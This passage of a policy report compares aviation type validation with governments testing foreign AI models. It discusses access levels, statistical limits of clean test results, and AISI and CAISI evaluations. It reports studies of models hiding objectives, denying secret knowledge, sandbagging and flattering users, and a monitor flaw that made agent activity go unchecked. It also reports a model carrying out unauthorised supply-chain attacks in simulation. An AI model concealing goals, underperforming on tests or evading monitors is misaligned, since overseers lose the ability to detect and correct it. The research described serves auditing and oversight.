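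EASA was also slightly less independent than it claimed. When it cleared the aircraft, Ky said the agency had run its own flight and simulator tests "and did not rely on others". But EASA acknowledged in a footnote to its report that it had relied partly on other regulators' tests for one failure case, because the pandemic had limited its pilots' access to Boeing's simulator. It planned to finish the work after the aircraft returned to service. This sensible compromise shows how hard full independence is, even for a large agency whose approval the manufacturer badly needs.

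EASA's review took about 20 experts around 20 months, or about 33 person-years if all of them worked on it full-time. EASA had nearly as many experts on this one aircraft as the FAA's Boeing office had engineers for all of Boeing's programmes. Few importing countries could staff even one such review.

Europe's separate decision kept the aircraft grounded there ten weeks longer than in the United States, where it was out of service for 20 months, mostly because Boeing had to redesign it and the FAA had to approve the changes. EASA published its draft conditions on 24 November 2020, six days after the FAA's clearance, and spent much of the remaining time on a public consultation. It received 38 comments and made no major changes. Questions from EASA and Transport Canada may also have lengthened the shared part of the process, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

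### More independence, for some aircraft

In January 2021 Ky told the European Parliament that the crashes had changed EASA's policy. Under the agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 2011, EASA had gradually reduced its involvement in aircraft that the FAA had approved. "We have stopped this trend," he said, according to Aviation Today, and promised that EASA would make its own safety assessments of American projects. Its specialists in how pilots interact with machines would also join each project as early as possible, while the manufacturer could still change the design.

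The first large test was the Boeing 777X, a long-range airliner that had begun test flights in 2020. In the same month as Ky's pledge, Boeing announced that it would modify the electronics that drive the aircraft's control surfaces, after discussions with regulators, and postponed the first delivery to late 2023. By October 2025 it had moved the date to 2027. The modifications and delays can't show how much EASA's scrutiny achieved, because the FAA had also become much stricter with Boeing, and in 2024 damage to a part that connects the engine to the wing stopped test flights for months. But the modifications came before any airline had the aircraft, when a fault is far cheaper to fix than it was on the MAX.

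EASA's review of the C919 shows how long validation can take when trust between regulators has yet to develop. COMAC, a Chinese state-owned company, built the C919 to compete with the 737 and the Airbus A320, and China's regulator certified it in September 2022. In April 2025 Florian Guillermet, Ky's successor, said European approval would take another three to six years, which would put it six to nine years after the Chinese certificate. Brazil, which had worked with the FAA throughout, needed a week to accept the modified MAX. The comparison isn't exact, since the C919 is a new type and EASA has to learn the whole design, but it suggests that importing countries save more time through a long working relationship with the home regulator than through its certificate. An importing state that wanted to rely on a new AI regulator abroad would not have that relationship.

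EASA has since moved partly back towards relying on the FAA, through their June 2025 agreement on lower-risk projects. This is compatible with Ky's pledge if the agencies can tell which projects are risky. Boeing and the FAA misjudged this with the MAX, when they treated MCAS as a modest change to a familiar aircraft. A validating authority that insists on its own judgement can also face retaliation, as Canada did in the Gulfstream dispute of 2026.

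### How much one case can show

Three foreign reviews before the crashes failed to prevent either accident. Afterwards, the same authorities found a new fault and secured simulator training for pilots. Their later reviews were more thorough, but other changes may also explain the better result. The reviewers now knew that the flight controls had a deadly fault and roughly where it was. Boeing couldn't sell or deliver the aircraft in their markets without their approval, so it answered their questions. The FAA, under intense criticism at home, was cooperating closely.

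Reviewers of a new AI model rarely have any of these advantages. EASA's later review therefore shows what a second reviewer can do under nearly ideal conditions, while its first validation is a better guide to routine work. American export controls and the confidentiality of the accident investigations kept some information even from the joint panel, which the FAA had invited. An importing state that wants to examine a model's weights could face similar obstacles.

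The MAX is also a skewed example, since people study it because it crashed. If a European engineer had noticed in 2016 that the design relied on a single sensor, and Boeing had quietly added a second, there would have been no accident and no parliamentary inquiry. Successful second reviews leave few public traces, so the famous cases make second reviews look less useful than they are. On the other hand, many second reviews probably find nothing because there is nothing to find, and people rarely write about those either.

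Better evidence would have to come from ordinary validations. For every aircraft they validate, regulators could publish which areas they examined, what they asked the manufacturer to change, and which faults appeared later in service. That would show how often a second review finds a serious fault, and how often it misses one in an area it examined. Their specialists could also examine one randomly chosen area of each design, in addition to those on the usual lists. If the random areas contained serious faults about as often as the listed ones, the lists would be a poor guide to where the danger is.

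Collecting enough cases would take years. If regulators examined 50 random areas and found no serious faults, as many as about 6 percent of all areas could still have one, because at that rate a sample of 50 would include none about 5 percent of the time. AI testers could gather such evidence faster with the two-team comparison described earlier, since developers release models far more often than manufacturers release airliners. Both teams would have to publish their results even when they found nothing.

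## How much can testers find with limited access?

A government testing a foreign AI model usually gets only an account and a limited time to use it, whereas EASA had Boeing's records and simulator when it reviewed the 737 MAX again. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which sets out a method for investigating AI incidents, treats an outside regulator as the typical black-box investigator, who can see only inputs and outputs unless the developer cooperates.

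Limited access should lower the chance (q in the earlier calculation) that a second review finds, in time, a fault the first review missed. Researchers have begun to measure by how much, mostly by planting faults in models and having other people or models look for them.

### Three levels of access

In their January 2026 paper, Charnock and colleagues combine access to the model, information about it and time into three levels. Each level includes everything in the one before.

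| Level | The model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, written reasoning, versions that don't refuse, filters off on request | Sensitive topics in the training data, the developer's standing instructions to the model, how the filters work | At least 20 working days |
| AL2 | Further training on the tester's own data, the probability of each word | How the developer ran its own tests, settings for tools | At least 20 working days |
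| AL3 | All internal signals, full access to the filters | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update, AL2 for a model with a big jump in capability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the results. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires "appropriate" access but doesn't define it, and they read AL1 as the minimum that developers who signed the code must provide. The six testers in the earlier example, with three weeks and the filters switched on, would have less access than even AL1 requires.

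One kind of access can partly make up for another. If a model refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times in 10,000, a tester who sees only the replies would have to ask about 30,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing it comply. With access to the probability of each possible first word, the tester may notice the weakness after one query. But deeper access is of little use if a team has no time to use it, and Charnock and colleagues expect reviews of three weeks or less to find mainly the obvious problems.

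### What developers have granted

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the access that eight developers had given outside testers as of November 2025. Much of its information came from the companies' own survey answers. The figure for Anthropic's testing time comes from Charnock and colleagues.

| Developer and model | Deepest access reported | Longest time before release |
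|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | An early version, through a programming interface | A week or less |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | A version that doesn't refuse, with no filters | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | The model with its filters off | Three to five weeks |
| xAI, Grok-4 | A version that doesn't refuse, with no filters | More than five weeks |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A version that doesn't refuse, with no filters | Not given |
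| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |

None of the eight reported giving outsiders white-box access before release. The EU code treats 20 working days, or four weeks, as enough for most evaluations. OpenAI's longest testing period was shorter than that. xAI's was longer, but xAI didn't name its testers, and Charnock and colleagues, writing two months later, knew of no developer that had allowed more than 20 days. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, in the bottom row, are open-weight models, so after release anyone could see more of them than outside testers saw of GPT-5.

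Developers also control some of what the public hears. OpenAI lets testers publish freely about a released model if they tested that version independently, but it has the final say over what its own safety report includes from pre-release work. Google DeepMind doesn't name its outside testers, and its own staff rate how harmful the outputs are.

Most outside testers were still working through a programming interface by September 2026, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026). Their paper, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, also describes two visits in which testers had more access. In one, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about. In one case, changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity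 and become much less likely to check it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Testing the model alone could not have revealed the flaw, because it was in the software around the model.

In the second visit, which followed the break-in at Hugging Face, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*). They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host outside evaluators with access like an employee's. These promises are voluntary and give foreign regulators no right to send evaluators.

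### A flaw planted in a model

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes the best-known experiment on access, a game that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025. They trained a model to seek high ratings from the automated scorer that rates answers during training, whether or not this helped the user. For example, the model recommended bottled water too often. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams who knew nothing about the aim then tried to find it. Three could examine the model's weights and training data, and the fourth could only query the model.

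Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. Goyal and colleagues point out that the team that failed was the only one limited to queries.

Four teams provide only weak evidence that black-box testing isn't good enough, though people often cite the result for that claim. If access had made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The winners also had two advantages, the weights and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered. The researchers had planted the flaw partly by training the model on invented documents that described it, so a search of the data could turn up something close to the answer. A real developer's training data would seldom describe a flaw that nobody knew about.

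In July 2025 Anthropic replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent working alone found the flaw in 13 percent of attempts under realistic conditions. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42 percent. Tools for searching the training data and for interpreting the model's internal signals were key to winning. But Anthropic had developed the agents on this same game, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar flaw.

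### Do later experiments agree?

Testers with limited access can find only part of what a model hides. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (October 2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, gave advice suited to a woman but said it didn't know the user's gender. The researchers tried various ways of drawing out the secret and gave the results to an AI auditor, which had to guess it. The most effective methods were black-box. In one, the tester writes the first few words of the model's own reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model finish the sentence. Reading the model's internal signals also helped, but less. The auditor knew what sort of secret to look for, which made its job easier than a real tester's.

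*AuditBench*, from February 2026, is a much larger comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They then trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

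With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts. The three best tools were all black-box and raised this to between 51.6 and 58 percent. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, then had the tested model continue raw text, finish a reply someone else had started, or write the user's side of a conversation. White-box tools did worse. They raised the success rate from about 40 to 47 percent on average for the easiest group of models, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points for the models with the strongest training against confession. The investigator sometimes followed false leads from the extra data.

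On the hardest group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two points, and the average success rate was 22 percent. The investigator failed most of the time against models that hide their behaviour well, even though it was told there was something to find and had ten guesses. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might make better use of the white-box tools.

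But the winning methods needed more than an ordinary account. Commercial services don't always let a customer write the start of the model's reply or have it continue text without the usual chat format, and Cywiński and colleagues describe some of these options as non-standard. A developer can offer them to testers without revealing anything about the model's internals. An importing state that can't get the weights should ask for these options first.

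*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder problem that AISI worked on with Anthropic and FAR.AI, an American research group. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. A second team of three or four people had the weights of all five but was not at first allowed to train them. After 160 person-hours, it had judged one model correctly. It suspected all three honest models and declared one of the sandbagging models the only one fit for release.

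The team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and its score rose to two out of five. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test brought out the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try this on every test. The same training also improved some of the honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been holding back. The sandbagging in this game was deliberate, so the game is a better guide to dishonest developers than to honest ones whose training went wrong. The testers spent 240 hours, or about 30 working days, on this one question, while the importing state's team in the earlier example had 90 working days for everything.

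Goyal and colleagues asked whether testers could make up for poor access with more queries or computing power, and found that it depended on the task. More queries improved estimates of how differently a model treats two groups of people, while internal access added little because the difference is in the outputs. Internal access helped a great deal in detecting lies by four open-weight language models. Each lie detector's score was the probability that it would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 3,000 example conversations and no view of the internals, the average score was 0.90. Adding a view of a single internal layer raised it to 0.98 with the same 3,000 examples, and the average was still 0.92 with only 100.

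Seeing deeper layers added almost nothing for most of the models. If this holds for frontier models, a developer could give testers most of the benefit by returning the signals from one layer while keeping the weights private. This would not solve the problem of unfamiliar faults, because even with full access, the detectors averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds.

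In the third task, Goyal and colleagues simulated a developer who secretly answers some queries with the model's response to a different input. A tester who saw only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, no matter how many queries it sent. The models were tiny, with five inputs each, so the numbers won't carry over to a chatbot. Still, a government testing over the internet has the same basic problem, since it has to trust that the developer has connected it to the right model.

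Some researchers still firmly favour deeper access. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a white-box method that often found substantial bias where ordinary tests showed little. *AI Integrity* (2026), which covers models secretly made loyal to a third party, judges black-box testing insufficient for national security and recommends combining white-box tests with checks of the training data. That combination fits the results of the 2025 game better than a simple ranking of white-box over black-box. So far, the most useful additions to ordinary queries have been freer ways of prompting the model, permission to train it, and access to its training data, while the weights alone have helped less consistently.

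### What a clean result is worth

Testers often find nothing. Suppose a model fails at some unknown rate p each time someone uses it, and a team runs n independent trials. The chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5 percent and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. If people use the model a million times a day, the test results are compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that.

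To bring the bound down to one failure a day, the team would need three million trials without a failure. At one minute per answer, a person would need 50,000 hours to check them, or about 29 years of full-time work. An automated grader would be faster, but it makes mistakes, as the joint tests in Japanese and Telugu showed. If the grader catches only 80 percent of failures, the bound rises from 3/n to 3/(0.8n), or 1 in 800 after 3,000 trials.

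The trials also have to be independent. A team that sends 30 different prompts 100 times each has 3,000 results, but if failure depends mainly on the prompt, those results provide little more information than 30 independent trials would. The bound is then closer to 10 percent than to 0.1 percent.

The trials must also resemble real use, because the bound applies only to the kind of use the testers sampled. If all 3,000 trials were in English and a fifth of the country's users write in another language, the tests put no bound on the failure rate among those users. Some faults appear only in rare circumstances. One *AuditBench* model gave nothing but praise to people who said they were Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. If a fault's trigger occurs in one conversation in 100,000, a random sample of 3,000 has only about a 3 percent chance of including it. Models may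 also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Even a perfect random sample of requests wouldn't show how well a safeguard resists deliberate misuse, because criminals don't send typical requests. They will try different wordings until one works, then reuse it and share it. A safeguard that fails once in 10,000 ordinary requests may fail every time against someone who has found the right wording. Testers therefore have to search for the worst case. If they find nothing, how much that proves depends on how skilled they were and how long they had, and nobody has a formula like 3/n to calculate it.

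### Why developers limit access

Developers have real security reasons for refusing testers fuller access. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all. An intruder or a dishonest evaluator could steal the model, learn enough about its training to build a similar one, tamper with it, or find ways around its safeguards. Information can also leak by accident, thieves can steal an evaluator's password, and an account can stay open after the review ends.

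In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Even limited access carries some risk. Researchers have recovered part of a commercial model through its programming interface, and OpenAI has said that DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to train its own model on OpenAI's outputs. A team that works for several developers might also unintentionally pass knowledge from one to another.

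Hurel and colleagues propose matching safeguards to the kind of access evaluators get. Their matrix rates how severe each danger is for each kind of access, from sending simple queries to reaching the training data and the computers the model runs on. For each danger, they list technical, procedural and contractual safeguards and assign them to the developer, the evaluator or both. Following ordinary computer security principles, they say evaluators should get only the access they need, for a limited time, and everyone should plan on the assumption that someone will eventually break in. Hurel and colleagues also want developers and evaluators to agree on common names for levels of access, adopt shared standards for secure testing, and update both as new threats appear.

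Google supported the work, which may have made its authors more attentive to developers' worries. The bigger limitation here is that the framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. Most of its categories of danger include state-sponsored attackers, and a foreign government's testers work for a foreign state. An American developer might trust British officials with its filters but refuse the same request from a country with closer ties to Beijing.

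Developers can reduce the risk without refusing access. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators run white-box tests through a controlled interface, so that the weights never leave the developer's servers. Charnock, Williams and colleagues argue that work on the premises can be safer than remote work, because nobody has to send sensitive credentials over the internet. They would keep visitors away from unrelated projects and give them company laptops. Bank inspectors from the European Central Bank already work in locked offices with read-only access to the bank's systems. International nuclear inspectors may visit only agreed points in a facility, and the country they inspect must consent to each inspector. The nuclear arrangement is the closer precedent for AI, because it lets foreigners inspect sensitive sites in countries that don't fully trust them.

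*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that researchers broadly agree secure systems can make deeper access possible, but that what has been put in place falls short of what such systems could do. Part of the reason is that developers need staff to supervise visitors and answer their questions, often in the busiest weeks before a release. Some developers may also prefer not to have their mistakes found. Developers decide who gets access and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a stated security concern is real.

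### Which claims testing can support

Black-box testing works well for claims that a single example can prove. If a tester gets a model to break into a well-defended computer, the model can do it, even if later attempts fail. If a tester gets past a safeguard, the developer can repeat the attack to confirm the failure. With enough realistic trials, testers can also estimate how often common faults occur. An importing state can do all of this with modest access.

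Testers with limited access can't show that a model lacks a dangerous capability or has no hidden flaw. If a model fails to help with a weapon, it may not know how, its filters may have stopped it, or the tester may have asked badly. Turning off the filters rules out the second explanation, and training the model on the task makes the third less likely. Some doubt remains even then, since Taylor and colleagues' testers had the weights and still cleared the wrong model. The same doubt limits how far a country can rely on the home regulator. A statement from Washington that a model has no dangerous hidden behaviour would deserve more trust than the same statement from a team with a customer account, but much less than a type certificate for an aircraft.

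Larger games would show how much each kind of access helps. Researchers would need roughly 55 teams with a given kind of access and 55 without it to tell reliably whether it raises a team's chance of success from 50 to 75 percent. Only AI investigators can play that often, so people would also have to play some of the same games to check that what helps AI investigators also helps humans. The researchers should give some teams the weights without the training data and others the data without the weights, because the 2025 game mixed the two.

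An importing state also needs to know how good its own testers are. To test this, a developer could plant ten faults in copies of a frontier model and let the state's institute look for them with the access and time it would have in a real review. In the earlier example, a clean report from a team that finds 20 percent of serious faults lowered the chance that a serious fault remained from 2 percent to only about 1.6 percent. If the team found 80 percent, a clean report would lower it to about 0.4 percent. Institutes can start without a developer's permission by planting faults in open-weight models for each other to find.

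## What have government testers found in foreign models, and what does the work take?

A government's testing record shows what its staff found but gives little idea of what they missed, because nobody knows how many faults a real model has. In experiments where researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what the testers should find. Britain and the United States have the fullest public records. Britain has mostly tested American models, often before release and with the developers' permission. The United States has acted as an importing state by testing Chinese models that anyone can download.

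### British tests of American models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, according to CEPA, judged it too dangerous to release. AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to check that judgement, and it published its findings within a week. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73 percent success rate at finding hidden flags in expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

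AISI also uses "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model has to take over in many connected steps. The main one, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. The table shows how far several models got, including two Chinese open-weight models. (AISI gave the missing averages only on a chart.)

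| Model | Home state | Announced or released | Average steps completed | Full attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | February 2026 | 16 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | US | April 2026 | 22 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | US | – | – | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | US | April 2026 | – | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | June 2026 | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | 17 | 1 |

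AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the later version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had failed to complete. Anthropic had improved the model without changing its name, so a country that relied on AISI's April result would have underestimated the model's capability by May.

Ten attempts is a small sample. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45 percent on The Last Ones, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The Cooling Tower result is better evidence that the later version was stronger.

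AISI's figures also let outsiders check Anthropic's claims about its own model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released to the public, exactly matched the first version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. An importing state that had heard only from Anthropic might have worried about the wrong model, or about only one of the two.

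Others have sometimes made AISI's findings sound more alarming than they were. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. AISI's test ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. CEPA, however, wrote that AISI had warned that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". A government that relies on another country's tests should read the original report, because secondhand accounts tend to leave out the caveats.

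The tests are also becoming too easy for the strongest models. AISI measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by so much that the tests could barely measure them. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

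### Faults found before release

AISI's other main product is a private list of faults for the developer. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA. CEPA also says AISI has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and found major safety gaps in every leading one. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it found dozens of vulnerabilities before release. In the March 2026 parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) told MPs that AISI's testing had found "a large number" of vulnerabilities.

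These findings are the best evidence so far that a foreign government can improve a frontier model. AISI found faults that the developer had missed or left in, though it's less clear whether American government testers would have found them too. The totals also mix weaknesses of very different severity and don't show how many faults AISI missed.

AISI has begun to test how models behave when nobody asks them to do harm. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. Importing states need to know whether any model they plan to use as an agent behaves this way, and its developer might be slow to disclose it.

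### American tests of Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of several DeepSeek models, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and it tested Kimi K3 jointly with AISI. The GLM-5.2 evaluation is a good example of what a government can do without the developer's help.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on servers it rented, using the settings Z.ai recommends. It repeated two of Z.ai's published tests and got matching results, which showed that its copy was working properly, and then ran its own tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, about three weeks after the release, but it quotes a share value from 17 July, so CAISI must have revised it later.

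Z.ai had said that GLM-5.2's coding ability fell between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a public test of graduate science questions, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.8, with 91.4 percent against 90.9. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker on this test than even Opus 4.6. This may be partly because a developer can't train a model on test questions it has never seen. PortBench's greater difficulty may also contribute, since GLM-5.2 trailed by a wide margin on a hard public test of hacking as well. An importing state that looked only at easy public tests would have mostly accepted Z.ai's claim.

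GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results in CAISI's tests. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it never refused when it worked as an agent on ten tasks that involved building working attacks. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of 31 published methods for hijacking an agent worked on it.

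This comparison of safeguards is not quite like for like. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including the filters the companies run on their servers. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai runs on its hosted service. It acknowledges that tests of the hosted service might give different results, especially for safeguards. The results therefore apply to a company that downloads GLM-5.2, but they may understate the safeguards on Z.ai's own service.

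The Kimi K3 test was quicker and narrower. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their findings on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only some of their hacking tests. On a set of 41 weaknesses in the Chrome browser's engine, K3 never took full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. This was a useful correction to coding tests that month, which had suggested that K3 had nearly erased the American lead.

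### The tester's interests

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American models to win. The 2025 announcement of its DeepSeek evaluation quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted" (CAISI lists censorship and weak security among DeepSeek's faults). Officials in Brazil or Indonesia could just as easily apply his second remark to American AI. The Commerce Department has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CAISI now says its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and ensuring American dominance of international standards.

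So far these interests show more in the announcements than in the measurements. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and that it resisted hijacking better than other open models. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 about equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, and AISI reached the same conclusion using different tasks. Britain has less reason to understate a Chinese model's abilities, although AISI depends on American companies for access.

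Bias could still affect what CAISI chooses to test. Its duties include looking for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) and foreign influence in Chinese models, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on either. A country that distrusts both Washington and Beijing would want to choose its own tests, and it can do so with an open-weight model.

### What open weights change

An importing state that downloads a model's weights gets white-box access without negotiating with the developer. The developer can't change the downloaded copy, so findings about it stay true. The developer also can't cut off access in response to a critical report, as it could with a closed model.

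Neither government has used all of this freedom. CAISI did not test any version of GLM-5.2 with the refusal training removed, although a criminal could easily remove it. AISI made no special effort to bring out the open models' full abilities, and it says its results probably understate them slightly. So far both institutes have used the weights mainly to run the models on computers they trust. The training data also remains secret, which matters because access to such data seems to have helped the winning teams in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game.

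An assessment made after a model's release can help a government decide what to permit and what to defend, but it can't get the model fixed for everyone because nobody can recall the copies.

### What the lag lets a country infer

A country with no access to unreleased American models can still learn something about them from open ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. On the cyber ranges, GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind. AISI's headline figure of a four- to seven-month gap comes from these comparisons.

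That headline fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek's model. On The Last Ones, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not at the frontier of hacking skill even then. CAISI also put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier across hacking, coding, science and mathematics, according to Signal and Syntax's *NIST says DeepSeek V4 Pro trails the frontier by about eight months* (2026). For GLM-5.2, CAISI's results imply a lag of about four months in hacking and six overall. A country should use the lag for the skill it cares about, measured on the best open model available.

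The lag is most useful as a warning. If a closed model can do something dangerous today, anyone may be able to do it without safeguards in four to seven months, so a government can use that window to set its deadline for repairing hospital and power-grid software. It would be wise to leave some margin, because Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in July, only three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

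A country could also try to estimate today's closed models from the open ones it can test. Suppose its testers find that the best open model can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert one hour. If the length of such tasks doubles every 4.7 months, then closed models that are four to seven months ahead should manage tasks of

2^(4/4.7) ≈ 1.8 hours to 2^(7/4.7) ≈ 2.8 hours

The formula works only while progress is steady, and in 2026 it wasn't. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Mythos Preview was announced as a large jump. In CAISI's test of how well models build browser attacks, GLM-5.2 earned 21.4 percent of the possible points and Mythos Preview earned 57.2 percent. A country that had tested GLM-5.2 and applied the formula would probably have underestimated the American frontier.

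Testers also can't use open models to learn how well a closed model's safeguards work or how it behaves as an agent, because both depend on how the company trained the model and what filters it added. A country without access to closed models can't easily measure how far open models lag behind them. AISI and CAISI measured the closed models' abilities with the public filters switched off, which required the companies' cooperation.

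### Time and computing

In October 2024 the AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a written report. If these turn up something worrying, staff spend another week or two working by hand, trying new attacks and reading examples of success and failure. The deepest tier brings in outside experts and sometimes human trials, and can take several weeks. The published tests of 2026 roughly fit this scheme: they took a week for Mythos Preview and Kimi K3 and about three weeks for GLM-5.2.

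Computing is probably a small part of a review's cost. AISI reports that one full-length attempt at a cyber range, using 100 million tokens, cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts with Opus 4.6 would cost $850. AISI's full set of 96 hacking tasks, with five attempts each at up to 50 million tokens, would use at most 24 billion tokens, or $20,400 at Opus 4.6's price per token. Together, these tests would cost less than 1 percent of the $3 million that the earlier example assumed for a review, so most of the money in a real review probably goes to the staff who build the tests and interpret the results.

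A country that saves money by limiting computing may underestimate what a model can do. Models get further when testers let them work longer, and AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the 100-million-token limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes AISI's view that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". Still, ten attempts with ten times as many tokens would cost only about $8,500 at Opus 4.6's price, and hacking tests are among the cheaper kinds. Trials that compare people with and without a model's help need volunteers and laboratories or classrooms, so they will remain expensive even if token prices fall.

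### Staff, and the danger of the tests themselves

AISI has roughly tripled its technical team since May 2024, when it had just over 30 researchers. CEPA says AISI's early hires from Google DeepMind and other laboratories helped to win the companies' trust. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, told CEPA that it succeeded because it had early political support, freedom to operate, money and talented people. AISI pays less than the private sector, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so it has to attract people in other ways, such as by offering early access to the models. A new institute without that access will find recruiting harder. Helen Wilson, a senior official in Australia's industry department, told the parliamentary inquiry in September 2026 that the country's AI Safety Institute had hired Australians working in Silicon Valley to come home (Information Age).

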